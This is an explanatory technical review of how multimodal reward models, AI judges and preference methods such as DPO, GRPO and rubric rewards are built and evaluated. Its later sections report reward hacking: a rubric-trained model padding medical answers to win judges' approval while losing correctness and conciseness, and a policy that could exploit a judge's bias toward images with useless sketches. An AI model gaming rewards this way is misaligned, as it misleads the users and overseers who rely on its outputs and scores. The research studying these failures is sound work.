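The generative design alone made little difference. It beat a model that outputs a single score by one or two points at this size, but lost by similar margins when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model. Most of MSRL's gain came from the text stage. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 75.9% to 68.8% without the text stage, but only to 72.6% without the final stage with images. The drop to 68.8% may not be entirely due to losing the text stage, because that test also removed the initial fine-tuning on explanations.

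A pairwise judge is also difficult to use for training another model, because it only picks the better answer, while reinforcement learning requires a score for each one. *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) first trains the judge by reinforcement learning, then has it score answers by comparing them within a group. Across seven benchmarks, this improved four vision-language models by 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary RLHF with a score-only reward model. The improvement grew almost in proportion to the number of candidate answers.

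Comparing a group of answers in pairs can take a lot of computation. Eight answers need eight scores if judged singly, but they form 28 pairs, and the judge writes an explanation for each pair it compares. A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, and checking every pair in both orders to catch this takes 56 comparisons. *GenAlign* identifies severe position bias and prohibitive computing demands as the main obstacles to generative judges.

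Another way to use more computing power is to ask the judge the same question several times and take a majority vote. *R1-Reward* (2025), which describes an earlier judge trained by reinforcement learning, reports that accuracy kept rising with more samples. For MSRL's 8-billion-parameter judge, taking 16 votes meant generating 16 times as much text but added only 1.6 points on VL-RewardBench and 0.8 on Multimodal RewardBench.

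### Text-only shortcuts

A reward model that receives the photo can still learn to score answers by their wording. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, call such patterns in wording text-only shortcuts. They trained single-score models with eight billion parameters on three public preference datasets. In VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V compared four answers to each prompt. POVID's rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted. RLHF-V, the only one with human labels, pairs a model's answers with people's corrections.

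The researchers tested each reward model on new images from its own dataset and on the other two datasets. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on the model's own dataset and 68.1% on the others, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own test but 47.8% on RLHF-V.

Removing the images hardly affected accuracy on familiar data. Models trained and tested without images lost an average of 1.2 points, and models trained with images but tested without them lost 2.8. On POVID, a model that had never received an image chose correctly 99.5% of the time.

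POVID creates its rejected answers in a way that can teach a reward model the wrong cue. Suppose the question asks for a receipt's total, the correct answer is "$23.22", and the rejected version adds that the café has blue chairs. A model can learn that irrelevant description marks the worse answer. It will then do well on thousands of similar pairs but fail when two answers differ only in the total.

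Length can mislead a model in the same way. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer longer answers would usually be wrong on POVID. But when the researchers balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so length was only part of the problem.

To test whether shortcuts caused the failures on other datasets, the researchers split the pairs in each unfamiliar test by whether a text-only model got them right. Standard reward models, which did receive the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. A shortage of data was not the main cause of the failures, since a model trained on just 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the other datasets, almost as much as one trained on all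 79,000.

The proposed remedy uses the text-only model during training. Two copies of the same reward model learn side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, the algorithm compares their losses:

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_image)

It then multiplies the main model's loss on that pair by the weight. Suppose two answers give the total as "$23.22" and "$21.50". The text-only model gives each a 50% chance of being right, so its loss is 0.69. The main model, which also receives the image of the receipt, gives the correct answer a 90% chance, so its loss is 0.11. The weight is about 0.87. For the pair with the blue chairs, both models might give the better answer a 90% chance, for a weight of 0.5. The pair that requires the image gets about 1.7 times the weight of the other.

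Models normally learn a shortcut because it lowers the loss on many pairs at once. Reweighting reduces that benefit, so the model can lower its loss more by learning from pairs where the wording doesn't help. If both models had learned all they could, the weight would be roughly 1/(2 − ρ), where the image removes a fraction ρ of the uncertainty that the text leaves. The weight ranges from 0.5, when the image removes none of that uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it. The algorithm treats the weights as constants in each update, so the main model can't lower its loss by changing them.

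With this method, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Training requires a second model, but developers can discard it afterwards, so scoring takes no more computation than before. The method has fewer useful pairs to emphasise if the wording gives away almost every answer, since it can only use pairs already in the dataset.

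The difference matters when a reward model chooses between answers. The researchers generated 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, and had reward models pick the best. Without selection, the score was 43.4. A standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

Li, Wen and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every shortcut from a dataset because people may not notice them all. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the most obvious shortcuts when building the preference pairs. They took web captions and changed a single fact in each, such as replacing "red fence" with "blue fence". They treated the original caption as preferred and the edited one as rejected, so nobody had to compare them. The reward model has fewer irrelevant clues to use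 because both versions share an author and a style, and single-word edits like this one leave the length unchanged.

Other ways of making pairs without labels failed badly. When the rejected caption belonged to a different image, the reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. Another version, trained to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, scored 36% on that benchmark, well below chance.

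### How accurate the judges are

The older benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick the better of two written answers about an image. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, also covers answers that contain images. Its four tasks are making an image from a description, editing images, writing answers that mix text and images, and solving visual problems, sometimes with sketches. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs of answers for each task.

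For the first three tasks, nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers removed ties and pairs with large disagreements or an unclear preference, which left about half. For the visual problems, three people checked each solution's reasoning. The preferred solution had a correct answer and no major reasoning errors, while the rejected one had a wrong answer or seriously faulty reasoning.

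Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, matched the human choice in 74% to 80% of cases, depending on the task. It averaged 76.3%, compared with 72.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 64.6% for the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B. GPT-4o, which many earlier projects used as their judge, averaged 59.7%. Humans scored over 90%.

The way the pairs were selected exaggerates this gap. Removing pairs on which people disagreed raised human agreement, and removing pairs on which AI judges agreed eliminated many that the judges found easy. On everyday comparisons, people would agree less often and the models would probably do better. Much stronger models have appeared since Gemini 3 Pro, so the best judges of late 2026 are likely to make fewer errors.

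The test revealed a strong bias towards answers with images. In some of the visual problems, one solution was text only and the other included pictures. GPT-5 chose correctly 88% of the time when the better solution had pictures, but only 39% when the better one was text only. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was smaller, at about 18 points. If a judge with this bias supplied the reward, a model could get a higher reward by adding sketches that didn't help solve the problem.

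Judges were also less accurate when comparing two outputs from the same model. For image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right in 79.7% of comparisons between images from different models, but in 70.4% when both came from the same model. The other leading judges showed the same pattern on the first three tasks, though not consistently on visual problems. Methods such as GRPO compare several outputs from the model being trained, so a judge's overall accuracy may overstate how well it would guide that training.

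Reward models trained on human preferences did better than the models they started from, but often worse than newer general models. UnifiedReward scored 59.8% on image generation, up from 50.4% for its 7-billion-parameter starting model, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1% with only a prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that the trained models learned from the outputs of older image generators, whose faults differ from those of current ones. EditReward was the exception, scoring 67.2% on edits to single images and narrowly beating Qwen3-VL-32B.

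Judges that were more accurate on the benchmark were also better at choosing among outputs. When seven general models each picked the best of eight outputs, the correlation between their benchmark scores and the quality of their picks was above 0.8 on every task. Having GPT-5 choose among GPT-4o's answers raised accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, from 32% to 45%.

Li, Fan and colleagues found no such link among their own reward models. These models are small scoring layers on top of a frozen vision-language model. They have a few thousand trainable parameters and need about a thousandth of the computing that full fine-tuning needs. The largest version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 it scored 59.9%, while the same underlying model scored 64.6% when prompted to compare answers in writing.

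They then trained two scoring layers on different halves of their edited captions. The two tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged hallucinations. They also retrained a scoring layer on a captioning model's own outputs, labelled by automatic checks, and used it to choose among new captions. This reduced hallucination by 5.1 points compared with the captioning model alone, even though the retrained layer scored lower on every reward benchmark.

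The two findings are compatible because the seven general models differed widely in ability, which a broad test can detect. The small scoring layers shared one underlying model and differed mainly in which errors they had learned to penalise. Developers choosing between similar reward models therefore need to test them on the mistakes their own model makes.

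## Updating the model from multimodal preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can both update a model that answers questions about images. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes DPO as simpler and more stable, while reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO allow a wider range of rewards. Image generators need different formulas because they don't produce their output one token at a time.

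### One preference pair in DPO

DPO starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Rafailov and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt with the Bradley-Terry formula. This leaves the DPO loss:

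loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Suppose x is the receipt photo and its question, the preferred answer y_w gives the total of $23.22, and the rejected answer y_l gives the subtotal of $21.50. The reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 40% and 60%. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 80% and 20%, the logarithms of the ratios become 0.69 and −1.10. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.61.

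Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is stronger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher. If both answers begin with "The total was", those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel, so the update acts on the figures that follow.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, which can widen even as the correct answer becomes less likely. Suppose the probability of the correct total drops from 40% to 30% and that of the subtotal from 60% to 5%, while the remaining 65% goes to replies such as "I can't read this receipt". The loss is then 0.59, lower than when the model was right 80% of the time.

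In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed such falls in multimodal training and added an "anchor", a term that rewards a rise in the preferred answer's own probability. Anchors seem to matter a good deal. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that removing the anchors from their own method lowered its average score over five benchmarks by 2.2 points, more than removing any other component did.

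### Giving clearer pairs more weight

Some of the preference pairs in MM-RLHF are clearer than others. The answers ranked first and fourth usually differ more than those ranked third and fourth, but ordinary DPO uses the same β for both pairs. With dynamic reward scaling, Zhang and colleagues vary β with the gap δ between the scores that their critique-writing reward model gives the two answers:

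β(δ) = β₀ (1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ)))

With their settings (β₀ = 0.1 and w = k = 0.5), β is 0.12 for a gap of 1, 0.14 for a gap of 4, and never more than 0.15. Because β multiplies the update, the clearest pairs initially have up to 1.5 times as much influence as the least clear. The limit on β keeps a few extreme scores from dominating.

The researchers first tried an existing method for text models, which estimates the gap from the probabilities of the model being trained, but it didn't help. They suggest that their human rankings contained little noise to correct, or that the model's estimates were too unreliable for multimodal data.

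They tested the full method on three small models over 27 benchmarks. These are some of the results for the largest, LLaVA-OneVision 7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: win rate against other models (WildVision) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, average rate (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Hallucination: answer quality (MMHal-Bench) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.3% | 69.3% |
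| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge (MMBench) | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Video questions without captions (Video-MME) | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| High-resolution scenes, in English (MME-RealWorld) | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Some of the improvements did not extend to related measures. The MMHal-Bench quality score rose by more than a quarter, while the share of answers containing a hallucination stayed at 38.5%. The model became much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but its score for recognising dangerous objects fell from 82% to 76%.

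The table shows the combined effect of the new data and dynamic reward scaling. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on a fifth of the data. Ordinary DPO on their dataset already improved the model across most tests, especially in reading text and conversation, so the breadth of the improvement comes from the labels. Adding dynamic reward scaling improved the model further. The smaller comparison can't show how much of each gain in the table came from scaling, because the table's results used all the data.

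### Comparing a group of answers

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its distance from the average score of its group, divided by the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a reward model scores four answers about the receipt, which shows no tip. The scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

| Sampled answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "The total was $23.22." | 1.2 | 1.37 |
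| "It came to $23.22, including a tip." | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| "The total was $21.50." | 0.2 | −0.34 |
| "The receipt shows no total." | −0.4 | −1.37 |

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. In the usual version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the invented tip becomes more likely along with the rest of its above-average answer. Once most samples give the right total and no tip, the same answer will fall below the average and training will make it less likely, an adjustment that isn't possible with stored preference pairs.

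Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. If the four scores were ten times closer together, the advantages would be identical, so a group of nearly equal answers can affect training as much as a group with one clear winner. Dynamic reward scaling instead gives small gaps less weight.

If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This can happen on hard questions. Zhang and colleagues found that small models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all eight attempts. A model trained with DPO could still learn from that question if a labeller had supplied the correct answer.

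### Learning preferences without looking

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better, so the first model had apparently learned little from the images during DPO.

A model can lower its loss by learning which answer is usually preferred, without using the image. Suppose the question is "Does this receipt include a tip?" and the preferred answer is "no" in nine pairs out of ten. A model that becomes more likely to answer "no" for every photo lowers its loss on nine pairs and raises it on one. DPO cancels whatever the two answers share, but "yes" and "no" differ in how often they are correct, and the model can learn that difference from the text alone. A reward model can learn the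 same kinds of shortcuts.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily prevent this either. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, tested models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. On questions chosen to be hard to guess, three models trained with reinforcement learning did almost as well, or slightly better, when given a blank image instead of the slide. One of them, Patho-R1, scored 41.7% with the slide and 39.8% without it. The researchers suggest that a reward for the final answer can simply make a model better at guessing which answer is most common.

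### Contrasting one image with another

The mDPO method adds a loss that keeps the preferred answer fixed and changes the image. In the formula below, m is the true image, m′ is an altered one and q is the question:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | m, q) / π_ref(y_w | m, q)] − β log [π(y_w | m′, q) / π_ref(y_w | m′, q)])

A general tendency to answer "no" raises that answer's probability for both images, so the two terms rise together and the loss stays at 0.69. The loss falls only if the model raises the answer's probability more for the true image than for m′. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a random crop of less than 20% of the original image as m′.

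On MMHal-Bench, 56% of Bunny's answers contained hallucinations after ordinary DPO and 42% after mDPO. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO raised the rate from 57% to 65%, while mDPO lowered it to 54%. Experts who compared Bunny's answers preferred the DPO version only 11% of the time. However, in another test, Bunny's descriptions covered 67% of the objects in the image with mDPO, down from 74% with DPO.

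The model can also lower this loss by learning to recognise cropped images, without checking the detail that matters. Deng and colleagues therefore used an image editor to change one detail in each picture, such as an object's colour, and rewrote the answer to match. Their edited images resembled the originals much more closely than images generated from scratch did.

They also found that changing the image leaves a term that the DPO loss ignores. In ordinary DPO, Z cancels because both answers have the same prompt, but changing the image changes the prompt. Their method, IC-VCO, puts both images in one prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". It then compares two answers to that prompt, so Z cancels again.

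The table shows average scores over five benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter models, with the edited images as training data:

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| IC-VCO | 63.4 | 66.8 |

For LLaVA-OneVision, ordinary DPO produced most of the gain. Switching DPO from generated to edited images, with their matching answers, added 1.1 points, and then replacing DPO with IC-VCO added another 0.7, so better pairs helped this model at least as much as a better loss. IC-VCO lowered both models' scores on one test of relationships between objects, perhaps because only 828 of the 19,453 edits changed a relationship.

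Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use two real images with opposite answers instead of editing images. For the question "Is necrosis present in the invasive ductal carcinoma?", one slide comes from a patient whose report records necrosis (dead tissue) and the other from a patient whose report rules it out. Their loss, Pair-DPO, raises the likelihood of "present" on the first slide relative to the second, and of "absent" on the second relative to the first. Both slides show the same type of cancer and come from the same hospital or other source site, so the model cannot use the usual answer or the site's staining style to tell them apart.

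When a model answered differently for the two slides, the researchers checked whether its answer had changed in the right direction. It had in 65.5% of cases after Pair-DPO, compared with 60.7% after a version of mDPO that removed tissue from the slide and 60.5% after further supervised training. Chance is 50%. The confidence intervals overlap, but Pair-DPO showed a clearer advantage on a separate measure of how much the answer probabilities changed between slides.

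Pair-DPO also changes the prompt between the two terms, so Deng and colleagues' mathematical objection applies to it. Its results suggest that a model can still learn to use the image despite the leftover term.

The method also improved eight general models on ordinary photographs, using NaturalBench, a set of questions that each come with two images and a different correct answer for each image. The share of question groups that a model answered entirely correctly rose by 6 to 14 points. But supervised training on the same data produced much of that improvement, and Pair-DPO beat it by only 0.2 to 1.7 points in accuracy on single questions.

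### Training image generators

Most image generators in this research are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by the text prompt. They don't produce token probabilities to put into the DPO formula, and a reward model normally scores only the finished image.

One solution treats the denoising steps as a sequence of decisions. The state is the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt. The action is the model's prediction, which determines the next, less noisy image. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward model or automatic check scores the result. PPO or GRPO can then make the predictions that led to high-scoring images more likely.

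GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, even if only a few steps determined whether the picture matched the prompt. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) instead trains a critic, made from a copy of the generator, to predict the final reward from each noisy state. If the prompt asks for a receipt beside a blue cup, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 during a step in which the cup takes shape, that step gets credit for the increase. PPO uses these estimates to update the generator.

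They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.96 with GRPO and 0.98 with the critic. On rendering requested words, GRPO scored 0.57 and the critic 0.59. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 benefited more from the critic, scoring 0.64 on GenEval compared with 0.59 for GRPO.

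The researchers trained on the same measures they report, so these results show how well each method raises its own training reward. The starting scores were probably also unusually low, because they turned off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely.

The other solution is a diffusion form of DPO, which replaces the probability of an answer with the error in predicting noise. Training takes a preferred and a rejected picture, adds random noise to both, and asks the model and the reference to predict that noise. If e is the model's squared error, the loss in simplified form is:

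loss = −log σ(−β [(e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref)])

The loss falls when the model gets better than the reference at removing noise from the preferred picture, or worse at removing it from the rejected one. Suppose β is 5,000 and the reference's error is 0.5000 on both pictures. If the model's error becomes 0.4999 on the preferred picture and 0.5001 on the rejected one, the expression inside σ equals 1 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Training doesn't require generating images, but it does require a supply of good pairs.

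### One judge for answers and pictures

In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a single judge, UnifiedReward, to supply preference pairs both for models that answer questions about images and videos and for models that generate them. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision 7B on about 236,000 existing judgements of such answers and of generated images and videos.

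To make a training pair, an answering model or a generator produces ten outputs for one prompt. The judge compares them in five pairs, giving five winners and five losers, then scores each output separately. The highest-scoring winner becomes the preferred output and the lowest-scoring loser the rejected one. DPO then trains the answering model or the generator, which are separate models that share only the judge.

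Training the judge on all four kinds of judgement together improved it. On VL-RewardBench, it chose correctly 66.1% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a version trained only on that task. Repeating the single-task data so that both versions had the same number of updates raised the single-task version's accuracy only to 49.0%.

That comparison doesn't rule out an advantage from more varied data, but another of their experiments better isolates the benefit of mixing tasks. A judge trained on 10,000 examples of each kind scored 58.1%, well above the one trained on 50,000 examples of the image-answering task alone. But the mixture needs some balance. When the researchers tripled the other three kinds of data, accuracy on generated video fell from 71.5% to 69.8%.

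The team used the judge's pairs to train the image generator SDXL-Turbo. This raised its average score on PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices, from 43.2 to 63.3. DPO on the original human preference pairs for the same prompts reached 54.3. The UnifiedReward version also scored better on two other reward models, but agreement among automatic judges is weaker evidence than human comparison.

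*Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) describes joint training in a stricter sense, in which one model learns both to answer questions and to generate images. Each of its 22,000 training examples contains a real image, a prompt for generating an image, and a question with a worked answer. GRPO updates the shared model using a weighted sum of the rewards for the two tasks.

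### Gains beyond hallucination and conversation

Most of the DPO studies that Nguyen and colleagues list aim at least in part to reduce hallucination, so there is less evidence on other abilities. UnifiedReward and MM-RLHF are useful to compare because both used LLaVA-OneVision 7B as an answering model, but UnifiedReward's preferences came from an AI judge and MM-RLHF's came from people.

The results were similar. Training with UnifiedReward's pairs raised the model's score on LLaVA-Bench (conversation) from 90.3 to 101.4, and on MMHal-Bench from 3.19 to 4.01. Its scores on MMBench (general knowledge) and MathVista (mathematics) each rose by only 0.3 points, and its score on TextVQA (reading text in photos) fell by 0.6. A video model trained in the same way improved from 52.8% to 65.0% on one set of open-ended questions, but by less than half a point on two of three multiple-choice tests.

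GPT models grade many of the tests with the largest gains, and they may reward writing style as well as accuracy. This is a particular concern for MM-RLHF because GPT-4o supplied some of the training answers and also graded the results.

The pattern has exceptions. MM-RLHF's seven-point gain on OCRBench is substantial, although the same model barely improved on TextVQA, which also tests reading. InternVL2-1B, the second-smallest model in the project, gained 13 points on MMBench. Deng and colleagues found improvements of about four points on BLINK, which tests basic visual perception.

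In mathematics, preference training may mainly have made the model less sensitive to prompt style. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on MathVista with three styles of prompt. Scores with the two weaker styles rose from about 59% to between 61% and 62%, while the score with the strongest fell from 62.5% to 62.2%.

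## Fitting the reward to the task in the prompt

A general reward model learns which answers people tend to prefer across all the prompts in its training data, and that average can be wrong for a particular task. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) gives the example of a question about what "superposition state" means in quantum physics. One answer describes a linear combination of eigenstates, which suits a researcher, and the other compares it to a coin spinning in mid-air, which suits a reader with no technical background. Nothing in the question indicates who is asking.

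The Bradley-Terry formula turns this kind of split into a weak preference. Suppose 60% of labellers have the researcher in mind and always choose the formal answer, while the other 40% always choose the coin. The gap between the two answers' scores settles at about 0.4, so the reward model mildly favours the formal answer for everyone, although each labeller had a firm view. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 60% share.

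Developers can make the reward depend on the task by giving the reward model a written criterion, scoring the answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), checking the answer with a program, or combining these methods.

### Stating the criterion

Each example in Jin and colleagues' benchmark contains a prompt, two responses, a written criterion and a label marking which response is better under that criterion, or a tie. The 3,725 examples cover nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. When the task is to replace the coffee in a photo with beer, one edit is better if the criterion is whether the beer is where the coffee was, and a different edit is better if the criterion is whether a small cake in the corner is unchanged.

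Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they disagreed about the winner. The researchers argue that explicit criteria leave less room for personal or cultural differences, but three people from one field can't show how widely that holds.

To train a reward model on such data, they add the criterion c to its input:

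loss = −log σ(r(c, x, y_w) − r(c, x, y_l))

Two training examples can have the same prompt and the same two answers but opposite labels, because their criteria differ. The training set combined 248,000 ordinary preference pairs with 69,000 that each had a criterion. GPT-4o wrote these criteria to fit existing pairs, and three other models checked that each criterion matched its pair's label.

The table shows how often each judge gave the correct label, with ties allowed. The first two columns show results for versions of the same reward model.

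| Task | Ordinary pairs only | With criteria added | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering text questions | 54.9% | 75.3% | 78.2% |
| Answering questions about images | 49.8% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Answering questions about video | 64.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Answering questions about audio | 55.7% | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| Generating images | 59.1% | 58.4% | 59.3% |
| Generating video | 61.1% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
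| Generating audio | 64.0% | 64.0% | 44.5% |
| Generating 3D objects | 64.9% | 67.9% | 70.9% |
| Editing images | 53.7% | 59.0% | 69.9% |
| Average | 58.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% |

The criteria helped most with questions about text, audio and images. They did not help with image generation, although about 17,000 of the training criteria concerned that task. Some of the improvement may come from the extra 69,000 examples rather than the criteria. The comparison with GPT-4o also favors the trained models, because the researchers chose the threshold for declaring a tie that gave those models the highest accuracy. With ties excluded, the full model scored 73.7% and GPT-4o scored 73.1%.

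A judge can receive a criterion and still choose by its default preference. To measure this, the researchers asked models to choose without a criterion, then separated the pairs where that choice matched the correct label from those where it conflicted. When the models were given the criterion, accuracy was lower on the conflicting pairs than on the matching ones, by 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conflicting pairs matter most because a criterion is only useful if it can override the judge's default. However, some of those pairs were probably just harder, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

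Such a judge also ignores faults that the criterion doesn't cover. If the criterion is which explanation a beginner would find easier, an easy but false explanation can win. Most real tasks have several requirements, but each label in this benchmark applies to only one.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric combines several requirements into one number. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula:

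r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here c_k is a criterion, w_k its weight, and s the score that answer y gets on it.

Suppose someone photographs the café receipt, which shows tax of $1.72 and a total of $23.22, and asks a model to enter the merchant, date, tax and total in an expense form. One answer fills in all four fields, fluently explains where each figure came from and offers to help with the next claim, but it enters the subtotal of $21.50 as the total. A second answer fills in the four fields correctly and adds nothing.

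A general reward model might score the fluent answer at 1.4 and the terse one at 0.6, since labellers often reward a clear explanation and may not check every figure against the photo. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people will choose the fluent answer 69% of the time. A rubric for the form reverses the order:

| Criterion | Weight | Fluent answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total matches the receipt | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
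| Merchant is correct | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Date is correct | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax is correct | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation is clear | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two answers differ only in the total and the explanation, so the terse one scores higher as long as the total has more weight than the explanation. If the rubric also gave credit for suggesting an expense category, noting the payment method and reminding the user to keep the receipt, the fluent answer could receive enough small rewards to make up for its wrong total.

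*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by marking each criterion as essential or additional. The reward drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. If the total is marked essential, the fluent answer gets 0 and the terse one keeps its 0.90. This suits a form that an accounts department will reject over one wrong figure, but it would be harsh on a long description of a photo, which may still be useful with one error.

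A rubric can also be the same for every prompt. *Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to compare two answers on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety before it names the better one. The team built about 41,000 training pairs from images, video and audio without human labels. A pair of models, usually one stronger than the other, answered each question, and two other models scored both answers and explained the scores. The team discarded answer pairs on which the two scoring models disagreed.

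Their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 71.8% over four preference benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for a version trained to give only a verdict. Explaining a judgement under the five headings therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much the headings and the explaining each contributed, because the verdict-only version had neither. The gains in practical use were small. When the judge chose among five answers from another model, accuracy was 0.6 points higher on images, 0.9 on video and 1.7 on audio than with a simple majority vote.

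Using five fixed headings avoids having to write a rubric for each prompt. "Accuracy" would cover the wrong total on the expense form, but none of the headings weights the total more heavily than the merchant's name or specifies the date format the form accepts.

Detailed rubrics have a different weakness. They mostly list what an answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria from rubrics for medical and scientific questions. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

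They trained a 7-billion-parameter text model on such rubrics, with a strong AI judge applying them. Three leading models then compared its medical answers with those of the original model. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they were not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness but nearly three points lower for conciseness. They also scored lower for factual correctness and relevance.

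The judges in this experiment were all AI models, and the researchers did not test whether a different mix of criteria would have prevented the decline. The explanation is still plausible, because someone writing criteria can quickly list the four fields of an expense form but not every false statement a model might add to it.

Rubric training does not always produce longer answers. A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 text prompts with an average of seven criteria each, which experts had curated. The average rubric score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became a third shorter. The researchers used the same 81 held-out prompts to decide which version of the model to keep, so the score gain may be somewhat overstated.

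### Adding automatic checks

A program that checks the expense form's total could provide a verifiable reward, which a fluent explanation would not affect. But the program checks only the total, so a form with the right total and the wrong merchant would get the full reward.

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, combine such checks with a reward model by sorting the prompts. If a question has a checkable answer, a rule scores it. If the question is open-ended, a pretrained reward model does. They then add two smaller terms:

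reward = accuracy score + length penalty + format score

The length penalty addresses a problem that appeared during training, when answers became steadily shorter and often incomplete. It applies only to wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group, so a short correct answer, such as the terse expense form, is not penalized.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 21,000 questions and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems with images. The starting model averaged 39.3%. Training with the reward model alone raised this to 42.3%, and using rules for the checkable questions raised it to 45.1%. The researchers say the reward model tended to give higher scores to wordy explanations than to correct ones. The length penalty raised the average to 45.5%, although one of the three scores fell.

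They also tried replacing the reward model with a simpler measure, the similarity between an answer and a reference answer. Together with the rules, it produced about three-quarters of the gain from the best combination of rules and reward model. However, similarity would be a poor way to score the expense form, because two forms that differ in a single figure are nearly identical as text.

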